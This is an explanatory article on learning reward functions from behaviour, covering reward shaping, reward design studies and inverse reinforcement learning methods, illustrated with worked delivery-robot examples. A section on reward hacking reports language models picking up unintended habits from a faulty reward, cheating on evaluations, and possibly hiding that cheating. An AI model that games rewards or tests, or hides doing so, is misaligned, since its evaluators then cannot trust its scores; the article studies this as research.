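# Learning reward functions without human labels, so that good and bad behaviour can be told apart

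## What a reward function does and why writing one by hand goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number. The training procedure adjusts the agent to increase the total of these numbers over time. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. People usually write it by hand, and hand-written rules often reward the wrong behaviour. Since 2000, researchers have therefore tried to learn the rule from data, at first from recorded behaviour and lately also from a language model's own answers.

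The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution $D_0$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the reward function $r(s,a,s')$. The reward function assigns a number to each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, though many papers use a simpler reward that depends on the state alone, or on the state and the action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

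A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, whose discounted return is

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$. A policy's regret is the shortfall $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. Both returns use the true reward, even if the agent trained on a different one.

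For example, a delivery robot might have three routes. The short route has a true return of 10, the long route has 6, and the third route, which ends in a crash, has −10. Always taking the long route gives a regret of 4, and always crashing gives a regret of 20. A policy that takes the short route nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 8, so its regret is 2.

Behavioural cloning does without a reward. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's actions from recorded states. Stanford University's course lecture *Learning Rewards* notes that this involves no reasoning about outcomes, and that the demonstrator may have a different body from the robot. The lecture also reports a robot experiment with 50 demonstrations, in which direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time. A policy trained on a reward learned from the same demonstrations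 succeeded 62% of the time, though it also had practice of its own. A reward is also more useful when the world changes. If roadworks close the short route, a policy cloned from a driver who took it contains no information about the driver's goal, while a good reward still distinguishes taking the long route from crashing. These advantages motivate inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

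### Sparse goals and intermediate rewards

For many tasks, the most faithful reward is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it does not. But an untrained agent may almost never succeed, and a long run of zeros provides no information about which actions were better. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping.

Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how this backfires. A bicycle moves along a row of states towards a goal worth 100, and loses 1 for each step. A designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A forward step now earns 2 and a backward step still loses 1, so riding one step forward and one step back earns 1. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than any finite reward at the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the same problem with a more realistic simulated bicycle.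 They rewarded riding towards the goal but did not punish riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football-playing robot that gets a bonus for getting the ball, and its accumulated bonuses outweigh the reward for scoring.

Some tasks have no single measure of success. The McGill University lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* describes a hydroelectric complex with three turbines. The operators wanted as much power as possible over the year, but also enough flow for fish to pass, steady turbine speeds in weeks 43 to 45 so that the fish could spawn, and a minimum volume in the second reservoir. The researchers spent a lot of time designing a reward to cover all of these goals, found reward hacking a major problem, and ended up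 using random search over policies. They still needed a score to compare policies (power produced plus penalties for broken constraints), so they still had to decide how to weigh fish against electricity.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a kind of intermediate reward that cannot cause the bicycle's circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and added to the reward

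$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and a penalty of about the same size for moving back. Over a whole trajectory, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If final states have potential zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, minus the potential of the starting state. The agent's choices do not affect where it starts, so this kind of shaping cannot change which policy is best.

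We can check this with two states. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to state B for a reward of 0. In state B, it can only stay, for a reward of 2.

- Staying in A for ever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Moving at once is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so moving is better by 8.
- Now add shaping with a deliberately bad potential, $\Phi(A) = 5$ and $\Phi(B) = 0$. Staying in A pays $1 + 4.5 - 5 = 0.5$ a step, worth 5 in all. Moving costs 5 up front and is then worth the same 18 as before, so 13 in all. Moving is still better by 8.

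By contrast, a flat bonus of 1 each time the agent stays in A is not potential-based. It raises the value of staying to 20, above the 18 for moving, so the best policy changes from moving to staying. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

In the example both policies lost exactly 5, and in general this kind of shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) concludes that it preserves the order of all policies, from best to worst. However, shaping cannot fix a reward that was already wrong, and engineers have mostly not used this kind. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful robotics work had relied on simpler bonuses that don't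 guarantee the order stays the same.

### Trial and error with thirty experts

Designers mostly guess a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues heard from researchers behind eight publications, and all eight teams had designed their rewards this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom said they did the same, and then observed people designing rewards by trial and error.

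The study's 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true measure of success was the number of steps, out of 200, without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

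Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its true score with the best achievable. When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed this test, but when they lay in opposite corners, 53% failed to encode the task. Nearly everyone (97%) had added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the measure of success alone.

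The transcripts suggest that this happened because most participants (83%) set the numbers by asking how good each situation was in itself. Only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink for ever and never eat, even though the numbers look reasonable as a rating of how pleasant each condition is. An agent that keeps drinking at the water collects 0.3 at every step, while a trip to the food sooner or later ends in thirst and a walk back at −1 a step.

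Trial and error also tied rewards to the algorithm used to test them. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12.

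This is one toy problem, and the standard was strict, since a reward had to work in all twelve layouts. But the designers' task was made easier by having just four numbers to set and, unlike the hydroelectric engineers, they knew the true measure exactly.

Since then, language models have taken over much of the guessing. They write the reward as code, read the training results and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such systems and reports that model-written rewards typically score far higher than human-written ones on benchmarks. But the benchmarks' own hand-written rewards turned out to be poor measures of good behaviour. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two raters (both authors of the paper) judged all nine unnatural. A simple script that hopped backwards scored comparably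 on "walk". In a simulation of scratching a patient's itch, a high-scoring policy at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. The circling bicycle is an old example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a recent one, explaining why the company's chatbot had started to mention goblins.

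After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced much of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". During training, a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style had unintentionally favoured "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it scored answers with either word above other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and still had the habit when it was finished.

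The goblin case is harmless, and it is useful mainly because the people who set the reward could inspect it and find the fault. This took them months, even though anyone could spot the symptom by searching for a word. More training on a faulty reward does not fix it. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), direct optimisation raised the reward that the agents could observe but left a hidden safety objective unchanged or worse.

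People also use the term for cheating on tests, although a model receives no reward during an evaluation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) points out that cheating there is evidence about what the model's training rewarded. METR, an independent evaluator, later found so much cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it was hard to say how capable the model was. METR (2026) estimated how long software tasks take people when the model completes them half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

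Models now cheat at very different rates. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that, in tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A low rate may mean that a model cheats less or that it has learned to hide its cheating, a possibility METR raised in June about future models with cleaner records.

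### Ranking the routes

The rewards so far have failed by making bad behaviour optimal. A reward can also be of little use even when it makes the right behaviour optimal. For example, a learning method might use observations of the delivery robot taking the short route to produce a reward of 1 for that route and 0 for every other route.

| Route | True return | Reward that marks only the best | Constant reward |
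|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Crash | −10 | 0 | 5 |

The short route is optimal under the 1, 0, 0 reward, as it should be. But if that route is closed, the long route and the crash earn the same reward. An agent that picks between them at random has an expected true return of −2, when always taking the long route would give 6. The reward is also poor for grading imperfect agents. An agent that splits its trips evenly between the short and long routes averages 0.5, and so does one that splits them evenly between the short route and the crash, though their true averages are 8 and 0. The constant reward is worse still, because every policy is optimal under it, including whichever one the method happened to observe.

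To rank all policies correctly, a learned reward must get the spacing between the three routes' returns right as well as their order. Suppose the learned returns are 3 for the short route, 1.5 for the long route and 1 for the crash. The order is right, but a coin toss between the short route and the crash averages 2, which beats the long route's 1.5. The true values are 0 for the coin toss and 6 for the long route. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates, that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward among the possible next states that leave each action's expected reward unchanged. For the three routes, the learned returns must therefore equal the true ones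 times a positive number, plus a constant, as returns of 2, 1.6 and 0 do.

### What "without human supervision" can mean

Even if nobody writes the reward by hand, learning it requires information about which behaviour is better, and people may have supplied that information in another form.

| Human input | What people provide | Where their judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A formula or program that scores behaviour | In the formula |
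| Preference labels | Choices between pairs of trajectories or answers | In every choice |
| Demonstrations | Trajectories of someone attempting the task | In the demonstrator's skill, and in the choice of demonstrator |
| Unlabelled recordings | Video, logs or text with no marks of quality | In what people chose to do, record and keep |
| None | No data about the task | Only in the design of the environment and the training rule |

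Most methods called "unsupervised" still use demonstrations or unlabelled recordings. Some papers use the word more loosely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* counts a method as unsupervised if it never sees the benchmark score, even though the method starts from a written description of the task and the leading examples rely on a vision-language model to judge images of the result. People wrote that description and made the text and pictures the model learned from. A language model that grades its own answers also learned from text that people wrote.

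Some methods use no human data. Stanford University's lecture mentions a game in which one player sets goals and another learns to reach them. An agent can learn a lot about getting around this way, but nothing in the game indicates that a delivery is a better goal than a crash.

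## From 2000 to 2008, inferring the reward of a demonstrator assumed to act well

Inferring goals from behaviour is older than machine learning. Economists call it revealed preference. Paul Samuelson argued in 1938 that a shopper's purchases, at known prices, show which goods the shopper prefers. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists a related topic from control engineering, inverse optimal control, which starts from a working controller and looks for a cost that the controller minimises. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to biomechanics, where simple hand-made objectives, such as moving a limb as smoothly as possible, often account for complicated movements. Stuart Russell brought the question into reinforcement learning in 1998, and *Inverse Optimization* (2021) attributes the problem's present form to him and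 to a paper he wrote with Andrew Ng two years later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy in a Markov decision process with a known reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the reward is unknown, and the goal is to find a reward function that explains a given policy or set of recorded trajectories in an otherwise known process. Whether a reward function explains the behaviour depends on what is assumed about the demonstrator. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally, so that no other behaviour would earn more under that reward.

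Behavioural cloning copies the actions instead. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. With cloning, the robot might learn to turn right at a particular junction, while with IRL it might learn that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which it can use to choose routes anywhere in the city.

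### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy. They worked out every reward function under which that policy is optimal.

Suppose the reward depends on the state alone, so that a vector $R$ can list it, one number per state. Label the actions so that the policy takes action $a_1$ everywhere. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities under $a_1$, and $P_a$ the matrix for some other action. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards, which is the state's own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

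$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays, that is, when taking another action once and then returning to the policy never raises the value. Both choices collect the current state's reward first, so only the next states matter. The condition is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every state, and substituting for $V$ gives

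$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

The proof in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses this approach. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the result as the proposition that the policy is optimal under a reward if and only if the reward passes the test.

A two-state example shows how little this rules out. An agent in state A or B chooses at each step which of the two to be in next, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and it always chooses B. Then $V(B) = 10R_B$ and $V(A) = R_A + 9R_B$. The inequality requires $V(B) \ge V(A)$, which simplifies to $R_B \ge R_A$. Knowing the complete policy therefore excludes half of all possible rewards. The pairs $(R_A, R_B)$ that remain include $(0, 100)$, $(-3, -2)$ and $(5, 5)$.

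The zero reward always satisfies the inequality, because multiplying any matrix by a vector of zeros gives zeros. Any constant reward does too, because every state then has the same value and it makes no difference where an action leads. A strict inequality would exclude both, but it would still allow a reward of one billionth in B and zero in A, which is hardly more informative.

Later papers call the set of rewards that satisfy these inequalities the feasible reward set. Because the inequalities are linear, adding two feasible rewards or multiplying one by a positive number gives another feasible reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extend the definition to imperfect demonstrators by including every reward under which the demonstrator's regret stays within a declared limit. They warn that the set still contains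 constant rewards, which cannot distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from worse behaviour, and that a solver may return one of these unless something else prevents it.

For the delivery robot, a demonstrator who always takes the short route yields only two constraints, that the short route's return is at least as high as the long route's and at least as high as the crash's. The true returns of 10 for the short route, 6 for the long route and −10 for the crash satisfy both constraints. Both are also satisfied if the returns for the long route and the crash are swapped, which puts the crash well above the long route.

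### The largest margin

Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing one reward from the set. They preferred rewards that separate the observed action clearly from the next-best action, and among those they preferred simple ones. This becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

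The reward must satisfy the inequality above, and every $|R(s)|$ must stay below a chosen limit. Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of the matrix for state $s$. The sum on the left adds the gap between the observed action and its closest alternative over all states. Without the limit, doubling a reward would double the gap, so there would be no best answer. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states, and increasing its coefficient $\lambda$ makes the estimated reward simpler, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

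Large margins and few non-zero rewards sound harmless. But applied to the three routes, with one reward at the end of each and a limit of 1, they produce the following answers:

- If $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1, the solution is 1 for the short route, 0 for the long route and 0 for the crash.
- If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the solution is 1, −1 and −1.
- If $\lambda$ is above 1, the penalty outweighs any margin and the zero reward comes back.

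The first answer is the reward that marks only the best route, so it is no help when that route is closed. None of the three answers separates the long route from the crash, and the objective directly causes this. Scaled to the same limit, the true returns are 1 for the best route, 0.6 for the long route and −1 for the crash. The margin is only 0.4, because the long route is a decent second choice. The programme gets a larger margin by lowering the long route's return to that of the crash, so it selects a reward that ranks the routes less accurately than the true one.

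When there were too many states to list, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, measurable properties such as speed or distance to the kerb, and searched for the weights. When they had only sample trajectories from the demonstrator, they started with a collection containing one random policy. They found the weights that gave the demonstrator the largest lead in reward over the collection, trained a new policy on those weights, added it to the collection and repeated the process.

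The linear programme is still in use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) writes it in a form that a free solver accepts, with $2mk$ inequalities for $m$ states and $k$ actions, which comes to 200 for a grid of 25 cells and four moves. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a softer version, in which the demonstrated action should beat each alternative by a margin of 1, and penalises any shortfall. This helps with occasional errors in the demonstrations, but the margin is the same for a slightly worse action as for a disastrous one.

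### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that does as well as the demonstrator. They showed that finding one does not require identifying the right reward, so they could leave the ambiguity unresolved.

They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ holds unknown weights. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

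$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The expected return depends on the policy only through $\mu(\pi)$. So if the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$, then for any weights of length at most 1,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

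The learner's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's under the true weights, because it is within $\varepsilon$ under all permitted weights at once.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng used a loop much like Ng and Russell's:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
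3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, train an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The delivery robot example shows why the weights themselves mean little. The features are whether the parcel arrives, whether the trip is fast, and whether there is a crash. The short route scores (1, 1, 0), the long route (1, 0, 0) and the crash (0, 0, 1), and the demonstrator always takes the short route. If the loop starts from a policy that always crashes, step 2 produces weights in the proportion 1, 1, −1, which rank the routes correctly with scores of 2, 1 and −1. If it starts from a policy that always takes the long route, the weights are 0, 1, 0 and the scores are 1, 0 and 0. In both cases the new policy takes the short route and matches the demonstrator exactly, so the loop ends. The demonstrations were the same in both runs,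 so the random choice of starting policy decided whether the reward ranked a crash below a slow delivery.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that the "reward" in each round works more like a classifier, separating the demonstrator from the policies found so far. Abbeel and Ng noted that step 2 is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the widest gap between two groups of points.

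The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator takes the short route on 70% of trips, takes the long route on 25%, and crashes on 5%, the average true return is 8. A learner that matches these feature expectations also averages 8, but it does so by mixing policies at random, including ones that crash. Alternatively, Abbeel and Ng suggested that the designer test the policies collected during learning and pick an acceptable one. At least one of them performs no more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the demonstrator, but the algorithm does not indicate which, so a person still has to judge the behaviour.

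The proof requires a fairly large number of demonstrations. With five features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 1 (on a scale where returns can reach 10), Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 5,300 trajectories for 95% confidence. This worst-case figure grows only with the number of features, not with the number of states. Their first experiments used 128 by 128 grids divided into 64 regions. About one region in ten had any reward, and each move failed 30% of the time. The version in the list above and a simpler one that avoids the optimisation in step 2 approached the demonstrator's feature expectations at similar speeds, with the simpler one slightly faster.

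Maximum margin planning, a variant from 2006, is more relevant to ranking. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the demonstrator must score higher than each alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is, and a violation adds a penalty instead of making the problem unsolvable. Very different behaviour should therefore score lower than slightly different behaviour. But a person chooses how to measure the difference. For instance, counting the states in which two policies choose different actions would treat a harmless detour as worse than a single steering error that causes a fatal crash.

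### Bayesian IRL and Boltzmann rationality

All of these methods return a single answer even when the data leave the question open. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing a probability distribution over reward functions instead. They started from a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before any observation, and updated it by Bayes' rule:

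$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\text{data} \mid R)\, P(R).$$

The term $P(\text{data} \mid R)$ requires a model of how a demonstrator with reward $R$ behaves. If the demonstrator never errs, one wrong turn makes the true reward impossible. Bayesian IRL therefore uses a demonstrator who errs in a regular way, choosing actions with probability

$$P(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big),$$

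where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. This is Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same shape. With $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach optimal ones. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and that regularity is what allows mistakes to carry information about the reward.

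Suppose again that the demonstrator always takes the short route. If the prior treats the long route and the crash alike, the updated distribution still gives a 50% chance that crashing is better than the long route, however many trips are observed. This is more useful than an arbitrary choice because the designer can see that the question is open. To settle it without new data, the designer could use a prior in which crashes are probably bad, which amounts to writing part of the reward by hand.

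The prior can also have too much influence on the inferred reward. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, combined a bell-shaped prior with the assumption that the demonstrator never errs. The most probable reward is then the member of the feasible set closest to the centre of the prior. With a prior centred on zero, this is the zero reward, or the closest reward to it that the constraints allow.

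The method also required a lot of computation, because Ramachandran and Amir explored the distribution by random sampling and had to recompute the value of optimal behaviour for each new candidate reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this computation by sampling the values and deriving the reward from them, which is much easier than the reverse. It also extends this kind of sampling to continuous state spaces for the first time.

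### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching, which many different behaviours can satisfy. Among the matching distributions over trajectories, they chose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, because it assumes the least beyond the match itself. Entropy is largest when the probabilities of the trajectories are as even as possible.

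Write $f_\tau$ for the total of each feature along trajectory $\tau$, and $\tilde f$ for the average of these totals in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise entropy subject to two constraints, $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a weight to each constraint, $\theta$ for the features and $\nu$ for the total, and sets the derivative for each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

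$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\tau + \nu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}, \quad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta\cdot f_{\tau'}}.$$

If $\theta$ holds the reward weights, then $\theta \cdot f_\tau$ is the trajectory's return, and the trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of that return. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to whole trajectories. But the derivation doesn't assume a reward. The weights are whatever numbers enforce the match, and interpreting them as what the demonstrator wants is a further step.

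To find $\theta$, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability of the observed trajectories. The average log-probability is $\theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau$, the features the model expects, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f_\tau .$$

The gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If demonstrators use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways rises. The gradient reaches zero when the counts match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies. In deterministic environments, the objective has no local maxima below the global maximum.

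Listing every trajectory is possible only for tiny problems, so the algorithm works backwards from the end states, adding up exponentiated rewards to get the probability of each action in each state. It then works forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state, and uses those numbers to calculate the expected features.

### Whole routes and single actions

Applying the Boltzmann rule to trajectories gives different results from applying it to actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their trajectory-based model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-based rule used in Bayesian IRL gives each of the two options at the first junction a probability of one half, so the two paths that share a road get one quarter each.

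This affects the inferred reward. If drivers use all three paths equally often, two thirds of them take the shared road at the first junction. The action-based rule then implies that this road leads somewhere better, by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, even though the apparent advantage comes entirely from the shape of the map.

When the environment is random, the trajectory version makes the demonstrator too likely to gamble. An action's probability depends on the average of the exponentiated returns that follow it, and a few lucky outcomes can dominate that average. Suppose a safe action always returns 2, and a gamble returns 0 or 4 with equal chance. Both are worth 2 on average, but the formula has the demonstrator gambling 79% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues accepted this as an approximation for settings where chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL,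 fixes the problem by averaging over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL.

### What mistakes reveal about the three routes

The demonstrator in the earlier example takes the short route on 70% of trips, takes the long route on 25% and crashes on 5%. If each route has its own feature, $\theta$ contains the three returns directly. The returns start at zero, so the model predicts a third for each route. The gradient is the observed shares minus the predicted ones, which gives 0.37, −0.08 and −0.28. After one step of size 1, the model predicts 46%, 30% and 24%, and with further steps the predictions converge to the observed shares.

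At the end, the predicted shares equal the observed ones, so each route's return is the logarithm of its share plus a constant. If we set the short route's return to zero, the long route's return is $\log(0.25/0.70) = -1.03$ and the crash's return is $\log(0.05/0.70) = -2.64$.

| Route | Share of trips | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 0 | 10 |
| Long | 25% | −1.03 | 6 |
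| Crash | 5% | −2.64 | −10 |

The order is right only because the demonstrator made mistakes. The long route ranks above the crash because the demonstrator took it five times as often. If the demonstrator always took the short route, the recordings would not show which of the other two is better. The gradient would keep lowering both of their returns without ever reaching zero, and if they started equal they would stay equal. More recordings of the same trip would not help, but a recording from a day when the short route was closed would.

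The spacing of the learned returns is less accurate. The long route's true return is 20% of the way down from the short route's to the crash's (4 out of 20), but its learned return is 39% of the way down. A shortcut that is as good as the short route but ends in a crash 30% of the time would have a true average return of 4, worse than the long route's 6. Its learned average would be −0.79, better than the long route's −1.03, so an agent trained on this reward would take the shortcut.

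This happens because the demonstrator is not Boltzmann-rational about the true returns. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who chose the short and long routes in the same proportion would crash on about 0.4% of trips, but this one crashes on 5%, perhaps through inattention. The method cannot represent inattention, so it underestimates how bad crashing is. If the demonstrator had been exactly Boltzmann-rational, the learned returns would have equalled the true ones times a positive number plus a constant, and they would have ranked every mixture of routes correctly.

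Kim and colleagues object that fitting rewards by likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't optimal. If a driver takes the long route out of habit, that route looks like the best one. A route that nobody knows about would score as low as one that drivers deliberately avoid.

### Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their road map had over 300,000 segments, and they described each path by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations.

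| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice of actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Same, using only its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL was the best of the five at matching drivers' routes, but by modest margins. It matched 6.4 percentage points more of the route distance than a rule that learned nothing from drivers, and about one point more than the action-based model. It was clearly better at assigning probabilities, typically making the drivers' actual routes about three times as probable as the action-based model did.

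This experiment measured how well a reward predicts the routes of competent drivers, not whether it ranks bad routes below good ones. Two decisions made the ranking even harder to test with these data. The researchers dropped about 30% of the trips because they were too short, too noisy or went round in circles, and some of those may have been real mistakes. To save time, they also compared each observed route only with a fixed class of reasonably good alternatives. Truly bad routes were mostly absent from both the observed routes and the alternatives, so the fitted weights reflect little about how bad such routes are.

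### What the methods needed

People had to choose the features, and Qiao and Beling note that this choice strongly affects how well feature-based methods work. Leaving out the wrong feature can reverse the result. Suppose the delivery robot's only feature is the trip's duration, which is 10 minutes by the short route, 20 by the long route and 5 before a crash. The demonstrator above averages 12.25 minutes. Choosing evenly among the three would average 11.67, so maximum entropy IRL must give longer trips a slightly higher return to match the demonstrator. The long route therefore gets the highest return, although the demonstrator took the short route 70% of the time. Abbeel and Ng proved that small omissions cause only small losses, but leaving out crashes is a large omission, so their result doesn't rule out a large loss here.

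The methods also required a model or simulator of what each action would do. The Pittsburgh map provided this for taxis. Ng and Russell's inequality includes the transition probabilities of actions the demonstrator never took, which cannot be obtained from recordings of the demonstrator alone.

These methods also took a lot of computation because they had to solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem repeatedly. Each round of Abbeel and Ng's loop trains a new optimal policy, and each gradient step in maximum entropy IRL needs a backward and a forward pass through the whole environment. This was manageable for grids and road maps, but much less so for a robot arm with continuous joint angles or an agent with camera input.

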